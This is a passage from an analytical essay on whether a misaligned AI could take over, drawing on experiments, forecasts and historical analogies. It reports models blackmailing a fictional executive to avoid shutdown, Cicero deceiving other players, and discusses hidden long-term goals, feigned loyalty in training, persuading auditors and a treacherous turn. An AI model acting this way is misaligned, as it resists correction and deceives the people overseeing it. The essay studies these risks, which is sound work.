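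The trade-off is also weaker when the subject is already under discussion. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be positive about social media with some people and balanced with others. The positive version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), about five times the effect of the eight weeks of secret persuasion. An official who asks an AI adviser what to do about a rival's weapons is in a similar position, because the AI does not have to bring up the subject itself.

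A scheming AI could also argue openly and hide only its reasons, as a surveyor might openly recommend a builder but hide the fee that the builder pays him. Agent-5 does much the same when it urges American generals to build robot factories. The experiment is reassuring about secret influence on the public, but it is much weaker evidence about advisers.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

An AI that cannot persuade someone might threaten them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gave 16 AI models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

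Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 trials, GPT-4.1 in 80 and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. GPT-4o did so in only 15, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The experimenters had told the models to promote American interests, which clashed with the company's new direction. When they removed that instruction and gave the model's replacement the same goals, Claude Opus 4 still tried blackmail in 86 trials, but GPT-4.1 never did. When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, none of them blackmailed anyone.

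The experimenters had deliberately closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody above him was reachable. Anthropic acknowledged that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown may have nudged the models towards using it, by suggesting that it was meant to be used.

The models might also have used blackmail because they recognised the scenario as a test. When the experimenters told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 6.5% of the trials it labelled as tests and 55% of those it labelled as real. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the high rates, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

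Johnson was fictional, so the experiment measured how willing the models were to use blackmail, not whether it would work. A real executive might give in, or he might confess to his wife and switch the AI off early.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test without any blackmail. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind the good behaviour cut it to 3%. A perfect score still leaves some doubt, because Anthropic also found that training on situations close to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

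*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models from several developers. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a frightened employee the evidence and wording she needed to disclose confidential safety results. Another AI played the employee, and the researchers were searching for failures, so this example doesn't show how often the tactic would be used or would work.

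### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

An AI with devoted users might not have to threaten anyone to stay in service. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular post whose writer said the old model had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life". Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

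OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in early 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and one woman wept over the "death" of her AI husband, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026). Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" (Fortune, 2026). This time the company went ahead, saying that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

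The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, and there is no sign that the model planned them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model good at responding to emotions can lead people to oppose its withdrawal, which makes attachment a safety problem. An AI that wanted to stay in use could encourage such attachment on purpose. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o once it had a replacement that most users accepted, so attachment may delay a shutdown more easily than prevent it.

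Many of the protesters were not emotionally attached to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%). Other users complained that the change had disrupted their work or that nobody had given them a choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 11% of about 57,000 posts as being about collective action. People who post under a campaign slogan are not typical users, so neither figure shows how common attachment is among users in general.

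Attachment might also make persuasion easier, but there is little evidence for this. In the basic income experiment, the secret arguments seemed to work better on people who already trusted the chatbot, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. None of the persuasion experiments tested a companion that someone had confided in for years.

### Could an AI talk almost anyone into almost anything?

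Today's chatbots are nowhere near "super-persuasion", the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything, which some scenarios come close to assuming. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is impressive, but more than half did not switch, and people give up nothing by supporting a policy in a survey.

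One reason to expect AI to become superhuman at manipulation is that it has already outperformed the best people tested. The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose products prompted to use facts. An AI that practised on millions of conversations and learned from each result might be far better, just as chess programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion. It might also have advantages that these experiments did not test, such as a cloned voice or control over what else its target reads. Even without such advantages, the con man Victor Lustig posed as a French official in 1925 and sold the Eiffel Tower to a scrap dealer.

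Sceptics can reply that a listener, unlike a chess player facing a strong move, can get bored and leave. The AI's main advantage so far has been volume, but people can only read so fast. At 240 words a minute, one of its 294-word messages already takes more than a minute to read. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining everything that had worked would shift opinions by 16 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. They calculated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add about 3 points, and noted that, according to some theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

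These figures are a good reason to doubt that ordinary argument will become irresistible. They are less useful for predicting what a far more capable AI could do with methods that no current model has tried. But nobody has shown that such methods exist, so a scenario that needs super-persuasion relies on a guess that they do.

Persuasion could do great damage without being irresistible. Amadori and colleagues list mass manipulation among the risks that worry even experts who expect AI to leave states and markets in place. A takeover might also require winning over only a few people. Lustig needed only one scrap dealer, so he invited several to a hotel and chose the one who seemed easiest to fool.

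In *AI 2027*, two votes on a committee of ten determine which of the two endings happens. An AI could swing such a vote even if it fails to persuade most people. If six members intend to vote for a slowdown, and the AI has a 20% chance of changing each one's mind, its chance of winning over at least two of them is about 34% (1 − 0.8⁶ − 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵).

Officials are harder targets than survey volunteers in some ways. They usually know more about the subject, they have colleagues who argue back, and they can lose their jobs over a bad decision. The six members would talk to one another, so if one of them repeated a strange argument, the others might become suspicious. If each side of a dispute had its own AI adviser, the advisers might cancel out much of each other's advantage, unless they were secretly cooperating, as they do in *AI 2027*.

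But officials often rely on advisers for facts they cannot check, and they may be no better than the participants in the experiments at spotting a false claim, especially one about another country's secret weapons. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could also use persuasion on its auditors. A company may have only a handful of auditors, and their job requires them to read what the AI writes.

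One defence is to delay decisions. In the 2025 study, only about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If officials responded the same way, requiring them to confirm any irreversible decision a month later would remove more than half of the AI's influence, as long as they didn't talk to the AI in the meantime. But a committee that believes its rival is two months behind might not be willing to wait a month.

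## Is better strategy enough to defeat humanity?

An AI that turned against people would start with very few resources. After escaping, Sable had 2,000 GPUs, while governments had the armies, factories and territory. Today's chatbots are far from being able to talk anyone into anything, so most takeover stories also rely on an AI that plans much better than its opponents. Whether better planning can make up for having so few resources depends on how predictable the world is and how well people can use their own AIs.

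### Small forces against large states

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with roughly 500 soldiers. Two years later he conquered Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of millions. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, kidnapped him in front of thousands of attendants, collected an enormous ransom and killed him anyway.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that an AI starting out in one laboratory might not need godlike technology to take over. Many people he spoke to thought it would, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. The Spaniards had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their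 metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Kokotajlo argues that conquest depends largely on convincing people to obey you. A small force beats one rival, recruits the losers and uses them against the next, so it never has to fight everyone at once. If 500 soldiers double their numbers with every victory, they have an army of 512,000 after ten. But if they have a 90% chance of winning each battle, they have only a 35% chance of winning all ten (0.9¹⁰). Cortés and Pizarro both came close to disaster, and Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

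By Kokotajlo's count, 98% of Cortés's army was native. Much of it came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. Peru was just as divided. Atahualpa had recently defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a war over the throne, and Huáscar's supporters had good reasons to help Pizarro.

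The Spaniards' reliance on local allies makes their conquests less impressive as feats of cunning but more relevant to AI. The Tlaxcalans sensibly used the Spaniards to destroy an old enemy, and the Spaniards treated them better than other native peoples afterwards. But the Tlaxcalans also helped install a foreign power that ruled Mexico for three hundred years. A government that accepted an AI's help against a rival state could make the same mistake for equally sensible reasons.

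Disease helped the Spaniards too. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor along with a large part of his people. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the war between the brothers. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports Restall's view that the Aztecs were skilled diplomats and that disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel defeated them. If he is right, the conquest of Mexico is weak evidence for the power of superior strategy.

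Kokotajlo's third example avoids the problem of disease. Between about 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, where Europeans brought no devastating new epidemic. But he had excellent ships and cannon, and he mostly took harbours rather than the countries inland.

Japan is a counterexample. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan was far behind in military technology, but it knew what European navies had done to China. It bought and copied foreign weapons, and within fifty years it had a modern navy and had never become a colony. A weaker side seems to do much better when it knows what it is facing and has time to learn. Unlike Atahualpa, who had never heard of Cortés, people have been reading about AI takeovers for decades. But if an AI improved within months, they might not have time to use what they know.

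### Winning after giving up a piece

Chess offers a more precise way to study how large a handicap a better player can overcome. In 2007 the program Rybka started every game of a match without one of its pawns and still beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5½–2½. In 2016 the program Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, a different head start in each of four games and won 2½–1½. But when Komodo played without a knight in 2020, it lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon.

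Newer chess programs can win with larger handicaps. Developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero to play with a piece missing. These now beat grandmasters in fast games when starting without a knight, and many good club players when starting without a queen. People do better with more time to think, because the program depends on their mistakes to win.

In the usual scoring of chess pieces, a pawn is worth one point, a knight three and a queen nine, and each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. A player who starts without a knight gives up 8% of the army, and one who starts without a queen gives up 23%. An AI that had just escaped from a laboratory would have far less than 1% of humanity's resources. No program with only a king and two pawns could beat a grandmaster with a full set. The odds matches show that skill can make up for some missing material, but their handicaps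 are far smaller than the one in a story like Sable's.

Chess also favours the machine in ways that a real conflict would not. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. An AI cannot rehearse a takeover and start again after each failure. The grandmaster also has to play alone, without the help of a chess program, and cannot switch the opponent off.

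The chess comparison also leaves out some of an AI's opportunities. A chess player can't bribe the opponent's pieces or persuade them to fight each other. Cortés did roughly that with people, and so overcame a handicap much larger than a queen. An AI could also invent a weapon or a way into a computer system that its opponents didn't know existed, whereas a chess player can't add new pieces to the board. The case that an AI could win after starting with very little therefore depends less on superior strategy with existing resources than on recruiting people or inventing new capabilities.

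### Plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people at hacking, engineering and much of science. But they doubted that it would gain a large advantage in long-term strategy, because they thought the world was too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much.

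Barak and Edelman's main analogy is weather forecasting. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Beyond that, a supercomputer does no better than someone looking up the average for the time of year. They expect politics and business to behave similarly. An elaborate plan that depends on what fifty people do over the next five years will probably go wrong early on, even if a genius designed it.

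Barak and Edelman also compared people's occupations with their scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests, and inferred that quick reasoning matters less for running a large organisation than for medicine. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. This evidence is weak because boards choose executives for several qualities at once. Basketball teams likewise want speed and accuracy as well as height, so the best players are rarely the tallest in the league, but height still helps. It is also hard to extrapolate from these scores to a mind far outside the human range.

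Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, made one of the better objections in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. She pointed out that some things accumulate instead of averaging out. Nobody can forecast next year's weather, but wealth and technology have grown for centuries. A landlord who buys a house every year can get rich without predicting who will rent them. Similarly, an AI could gather money and computers without knowing exactly how it would use them. Barak replied that such trends are simple enough for people to exploit too, so they give a cleverer planner little advantage.

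Another reader argued that an AI with no advantage at long-term planning would make short-term plans instead. If it is superb at hacking, it can break into as many computers as possible today and decide tomorrow what to do with them. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt stories in which every step goes as an AI foresaw years earlier, but it gives less reason to doubt that an AI could win by improvising and being a little better than people at each step.

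They also doubted that intelligence makes anyone much better at manipulation, using the example of trying to get a dog to give up a bone. A reader replied that people are clearly better at this than other dogs are, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

### People with AI against an AI alone

Barak and Edelman's other main argument is that people who face a superhuman AI will be more capable than people are today. They imagined two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. Both would have superb engineering, so the second would win only if an AI chief executive were much better than a human at setting direction, the skill for which Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter least.

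The human chief executive does not need to be able to invent everything the engineers propose, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to reach quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. An AI adviser could explain how selling a product at a loss would increase the company's market share, and people could then check whether it did. An AI with a strategy too complicated to explain would have to ask the board to trust it for years, and Barak and Edelman thought a sensible board would refuse.

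Chess also weakens this argument. Teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone. But Barak and Edelman acknowledged in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seemed to have taken place since programs became much stronger again, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. People might remain useful for longer in business or war, where they have legal authority and other people's trust, but they might also slow their side down by insisting on understanding each decision.

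The bigger question is whether humans could keep control of their AI tools. Barak and Edelman defined a safe tool as an AI with only short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and argued that such systems could supply most of AI's power. They thought training an AI to pursue long-term goals would be difficult, because it would rarely succeed and so would have little to learn from. If every step has a 10% chance of reaching a dead end, a fifty-step plan succeeds only about one time in two hundred (0.9⁵⁰).

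Later developments have weakened this part of their argument. By 2022, learning by trial and error had worked mainly in games, but companies have since used it widely to train language models. By mid-2025, the length of tasks AIs could complete on their own was doubling about every seven months. A plan to take over the world would still take much longer to carry out than a week of programming, but companies clearly want, and are getting, AIs that can work for longer without help.

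Training an AI on short tasks may not give it short-term goals. As one reader explained, an AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal could do well on every training task to protect that goal, and so appear to be a loyal tool. If people relied on many such AIs for protection, their side would be weaker than it appeared and might collapse when they most needed it. Barak and Edelman's comparison favours people only if they can tell which of their AIs are loyal.

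### Would defences keep up?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar argument about the AI 2027 scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay much as they are today. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer by 2029, and he found it implausible that a world capable of this would have no good protection against a new disease a year later.

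Buterin estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, which is typical of measles, each would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

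The calculation also shows how much depends on detection. If the sensors missed a new disease, people would not know to stay at home, so the reduction would be only sixfold and each patient would infect 2.5 others. Buterin expects devices that can recognise unfamiliar viruses, but people would have to install them before they were needed. Most countries left the ventilation in their schools and offices largely unchanged after covid-19, even though it had killed millions. As Buterin points out, an AI economy able to cover the prairies with factories by 2030 could also fit filters and sensors in buildings, but somebody would have to order the work.

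He is also unusually optimistic about computer security. An attacker with exclusive access to a brilliant bug-finding AI would have a large advantage, but if everyone had one, developers could find the same bugs before releasing their software. Similarly, he would protect people from manipulation by giving each of them an AI that runs on their own device and works only for them. At first, it might be enough to give one to politicians, officials and key programmers.

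These defences can be useful without being perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose. Suppose it expects to get 90% of what it wants by keeping the peace, all of it if an attack succeeds, and nothing if an attack fails. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%, so a defence that lowers that chance to 80% should be enough to deter it. The same defence would do less to deter Sotala's desperate AIs, which have little to gain by waiting.

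Buterin named three conditions for people to be able to defend themselves. The leading AI must not control every local police force and defence system, must not be able to hack all of them at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. The race ending of *AI 2027* fails the first condition, because the American and Chinese AIs have merged and no strong independent AI is left to defend anyone. Buterin argues that people can avoid that position. He opposes racing to build one dominant AI, even a well-intentioned one, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned.

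He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even with these defences. He would prefer superintelligence to arrive more slowly, and admits that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short schedule. His argument is most convincing if progress is gradual and several independent groups stay close to the lead. If one AI gets several years ahead, it might be the only side with these technologies.

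### How good are AI strategists now?

The board game Diplomacy tests some skills that chess doesn't. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022, Meta's AI Cicero played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, as its developers reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022).

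Meta meant Cicero to be largely honest, but *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. Still, deceit does not seem to be why Cicero won. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) set it against people in two dozen more games and concluded that it was better than them at tactics but worse at persuasion and deception.

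Researchers have since tested language models in simulated nuclear crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had models act as the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five models tended to escalate unpredictably, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario or instructions considerably changed what they did.

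In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against one another as the leaders of nuclear powers. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning something else. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in, even when losing, and threats usually provoked the other side instead of making it back down.

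These models could bluff, but their bluffs led to nuclear war so often that it is hard to call them good strategists. They were playing each other and recognized that no real person would die, so the games do not show that they could outplay a human government. The results are more worrying for a government that asks such a model for advice in a crisis. The model could do harm without a hidden objective if it treated escalation as an ordinary move.

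Forecasting is a better test of Barak and Edelman's claim about prediction, because the questions are about real events whose outcomes can eventually be checked. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that, on a separate set of questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

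AI therefore caught up very quickly, but it has not clearly pulled ahead. The gap was already about as small in spring 2026, so the bots gained little over the following season even as the underlying models improved. Barak and Edelman would predict this if the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. But the results would also look like this for a short time if AI were passing human level, and two seasons are too few to tell which is happening. The questions cover only a few months, whereas Barak and Edelman wrote mainly about plans that take years.

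An AI that forecasts only as accurately as people do would still have some advantages. A professional forecaster may spend hours on a question, while an AI can answer thousands in a day, including some that no human team would have time to ask. A strategist can also make some events happen, and can know when those events will occur without having to forecast them.

### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

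A team at RAND, a policy institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, asked what an AI could do with a good plan. The team's hypothesis, set out in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. Lead author Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a disaster that left survivors able to rebuild.

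They considered three threats:

| Threat | What the team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread, even for more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered disease | They could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI took further action against them |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | It could make the whole Earth uninhabitable | The AI would have to hide chemical production on a huge scale from international monitoring |

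Killing every human would be very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the RAND team thought that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, because some people could move towards the poles. Greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make even the poles uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. It was unclear what an AI would add, though, because people could make the gases without one.

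The study examined each threat mostly on its own, but acknowledged that a capable attacker could combine them and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand the next. It therefore does not set an upper limit on what an AI could do. It does show that none of these routes would lead to extinction by accident, and that a clever idea alone would not be enough.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the team had set the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone, as conquerors usually do. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could decide later whether to kill the survivors, and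 could take as long as it liked to do so. The Observatory also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of.

Defeating humanity requires only a takeover, but the Dutch surrendered to a German army that was already in their country and threatening to bomb another city. An AI would need a comparable force, or people willing to supply one, before a small number of deaths could have the same effect. The complaint about unknown methods is fair, but it can't be tested, and it would apply equally to any list of methods RAND might have studied.

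Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help, or deceive them, and hide what it was doing long enough to succeed. And it would have to keep running without human maintainers.

Superior planning could help an AI acquire the last three, but it could not replace them. In the disease scenario, the AI would still have to find and kill the people in isolated communities after most of the human workforce was dead. The Sociable reports that the RAND team thought the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then.

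## Would an AI need people, or gain by trading with them?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because people still do most of the physical work that keeps its computers on. Even an AI with no concern for people therefore has a reason to keep some of them alive. If machines ever do all of that work, people might still survive because an AI gains by trading with them, or because it gains more from doing other things than from fighting them.

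### What people supply

Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a map of the physical equipment behind AI, starts with mines for quartz, gallium and rare earths, which are concentrated in a handful of countries. Refineries turn the minerals into ultra-pure silicon and other materials, factories make those into chips, and the chips go to data centres at a few thousand sites. Roughly 600 undersea cable systems carry about 99% of internet traffic between continents. People run and repair equipment at every stage.

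Building all this equipment also takes people, and there are not enough of them. According to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*, the United States will need more than 80,000 new electricians a year. A power-line worker's apprenticeship takes four years, but large data-centre companies typically want electricity within 18 months.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR suggested a way to tell when AI no longer needs this help. AIs would be self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, they would need robots to repair power stations and buildings. They could make some extra copies by rewriting their software to use fewer chips, but to keep growing they would eventually have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

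AIs could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient, if people were still driving the trucks and climbing the pylons. Cotra doubts this would last more than a couple of years, because companies could grow faster and more cheaply by having AIs do this work. In the essay, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

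### How soon machines could do the work

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give estimates that differ by decades. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will become self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

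Lee's scepticism comes partly from a prediction he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he watched a small wheeled robot deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that such machines would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, although they worked well and needed no technical breakthrough. He thinks robots that can replace people will be much harder to build, since they need hands that can pick up an object without crushing it. They also need to be durable, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless to most employers, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

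He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these jobs. A sufficiently capable AI could also learn them by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error. She thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. A superintelligence might not need humanoid robots if, like Sable, it could design tiny machines that copy themselves.

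Current robots give each of them some support. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The count is uncertain, since Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry group's much higher figure for China alone. IDC expects yearly shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, which would require them to roughly double every year. At that rate, they would reach about 24 million in 2035. That would fit Cotra's forecast if the robots could do the work.

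Most humanoid robots cannot yet do people's jobs. By IDC's estimate, about 70% of the robots shipped in early 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The others usually do a single task in a controlled area, such as loading sheet metal at a BMW plant. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment robots that separate one type of fabric correctly 97% of the time. At that success rate for each step, a robot would finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). The general manager of the garment robots' manufacturer said they still cannot run a whole production process without people.

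Unfamiliar places are even harder for robots. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had not seen before. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. A robot that fails almost half the time cannot be left to maintain a power station, but the improvement from 9% to 56% suggests that better training can make robots much more capable without better bodies, as Cotra would expect.

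Self-sufficiency within a year or two therefore looks very unlikely. Lee's figure of 50 years is harder to assess, because his examples come from a time when people did nearly all the engineering. If AI speeds up robotics as it is speeding up AI research, the history of delivery robots will be a poor guide.

People also would not become useless as soon as AI became self-sufficient. In another essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages of automation. Machines reach adequacy in an industry when they can barely keep it going without people. No farm has reached this stage, because tractors soon stop working without drivers and mechanics. At parity, removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human partner now makes a chess program play worse.

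An AI could survive without people once it could make chips, power and robots well enough on its own. But it would still produce more with people's help until it became so capable that they had nothing to add, so it might want to keep them for longer than it needs them to survive.

### What dependence protects

An AI's dependence on people would protect them much better against extinction than against takeover. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed them would destroy itself, but one that took control could make people keep working. Lee imagined a society whose workers wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. He thought this would become possible at least a decade before robots could replace people, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

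An AI's need for people also does not protect everyone. Cotra guessed that AI currently needs tens of millions of people, and 50 million would be about 0.6% of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so a sensible AI would keep many more, but it might not need everyone. In the story about Sable, a tenth of humanity dies and the data centres keep running.

Cotra wants researchers to track how this number falls, because the danger changes as it does. An AI that depended on 50 million people would need the cooperation of whole countries, while one that depended on only a thousand could manage with a small group who had joined it willingly or were too frightened to refuse.

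Dependence gives a misaligned AI another reason to put off a treacherous turn, since it needs people to keep supplying it with computers and robots. Its good behaviour in the meantime would therefore reveal little about its aims. Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency instead, but an honest AI might also recommend robot factories because its owners would make money from them. Secret attempts to obtain robots or power supplies would be stronger evidence of misalignment.

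### A thief with a reason to hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson doubts that an AI would take everything as soon as it could, even if it gave no weight to human welfare. He compares such an AI to rulers and bandits, who often leave their victims something.

In his basic model, a superintelligence wants to make paper clips and needs zinc, which belongs to people. It can buy the zinc or steal it. It gains most from stealing and getting away with it, less from buying, and least from stealing and being punished. After a theft, people will punish the AI if doing so hurts them less than losing the zinc. For example, if the stolen zinc was worth 8 and people would lose 3 by recovering it and punishing the AI, they should punish. The AI can work this out in advance, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 12 by punishing, they are better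 off accepting the theft, and the AI steals.

A government could respond with fines, limits on electricity or a ban from the internet. None of these would work against an AI stronger than every government, so Thompson then asked what else might restrain it.

**Rivals.** Suppose there are several superintelligences, each too strong for people to resist but unable to rob the others. If one takes everything, people can move their business to another's territory. An AI that wants to keep them will only skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let a full theft yield S this year and s in each later year, after people have left, and let skimming yield T every year. Let d be the AI's discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit of zinc next year. It should skim if

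d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is what the AI would lose next year by driving people away, as it values that loss today. The right side is what it gains this year by taking everything.

Being able to leave protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If the AIs agreed to treat people equally badly, as the American and Chinese AIs might in *AI 2027*, moving wouldn't help. A ruler who is losing people can also stop them from leaving, as East Germany did by building the Berlin Wall in 1961 after millions of its citizens had left for the West.

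**A patient monopolist.** Thompson argues that even if one AI dominates and people have nowhere to flee, they might still keep something, because the AI has an encompassing interest. This is a ruler's stake in what its subjects produce, which gives it a reason not to take everything. The economist Mancur Olson used this idea to explain why a bandit who settles down and rules a territory may do less damage than one who is passing through. If the settled bandit takes all the grain, nobody will plant any next year, so he does better with a regular tax.

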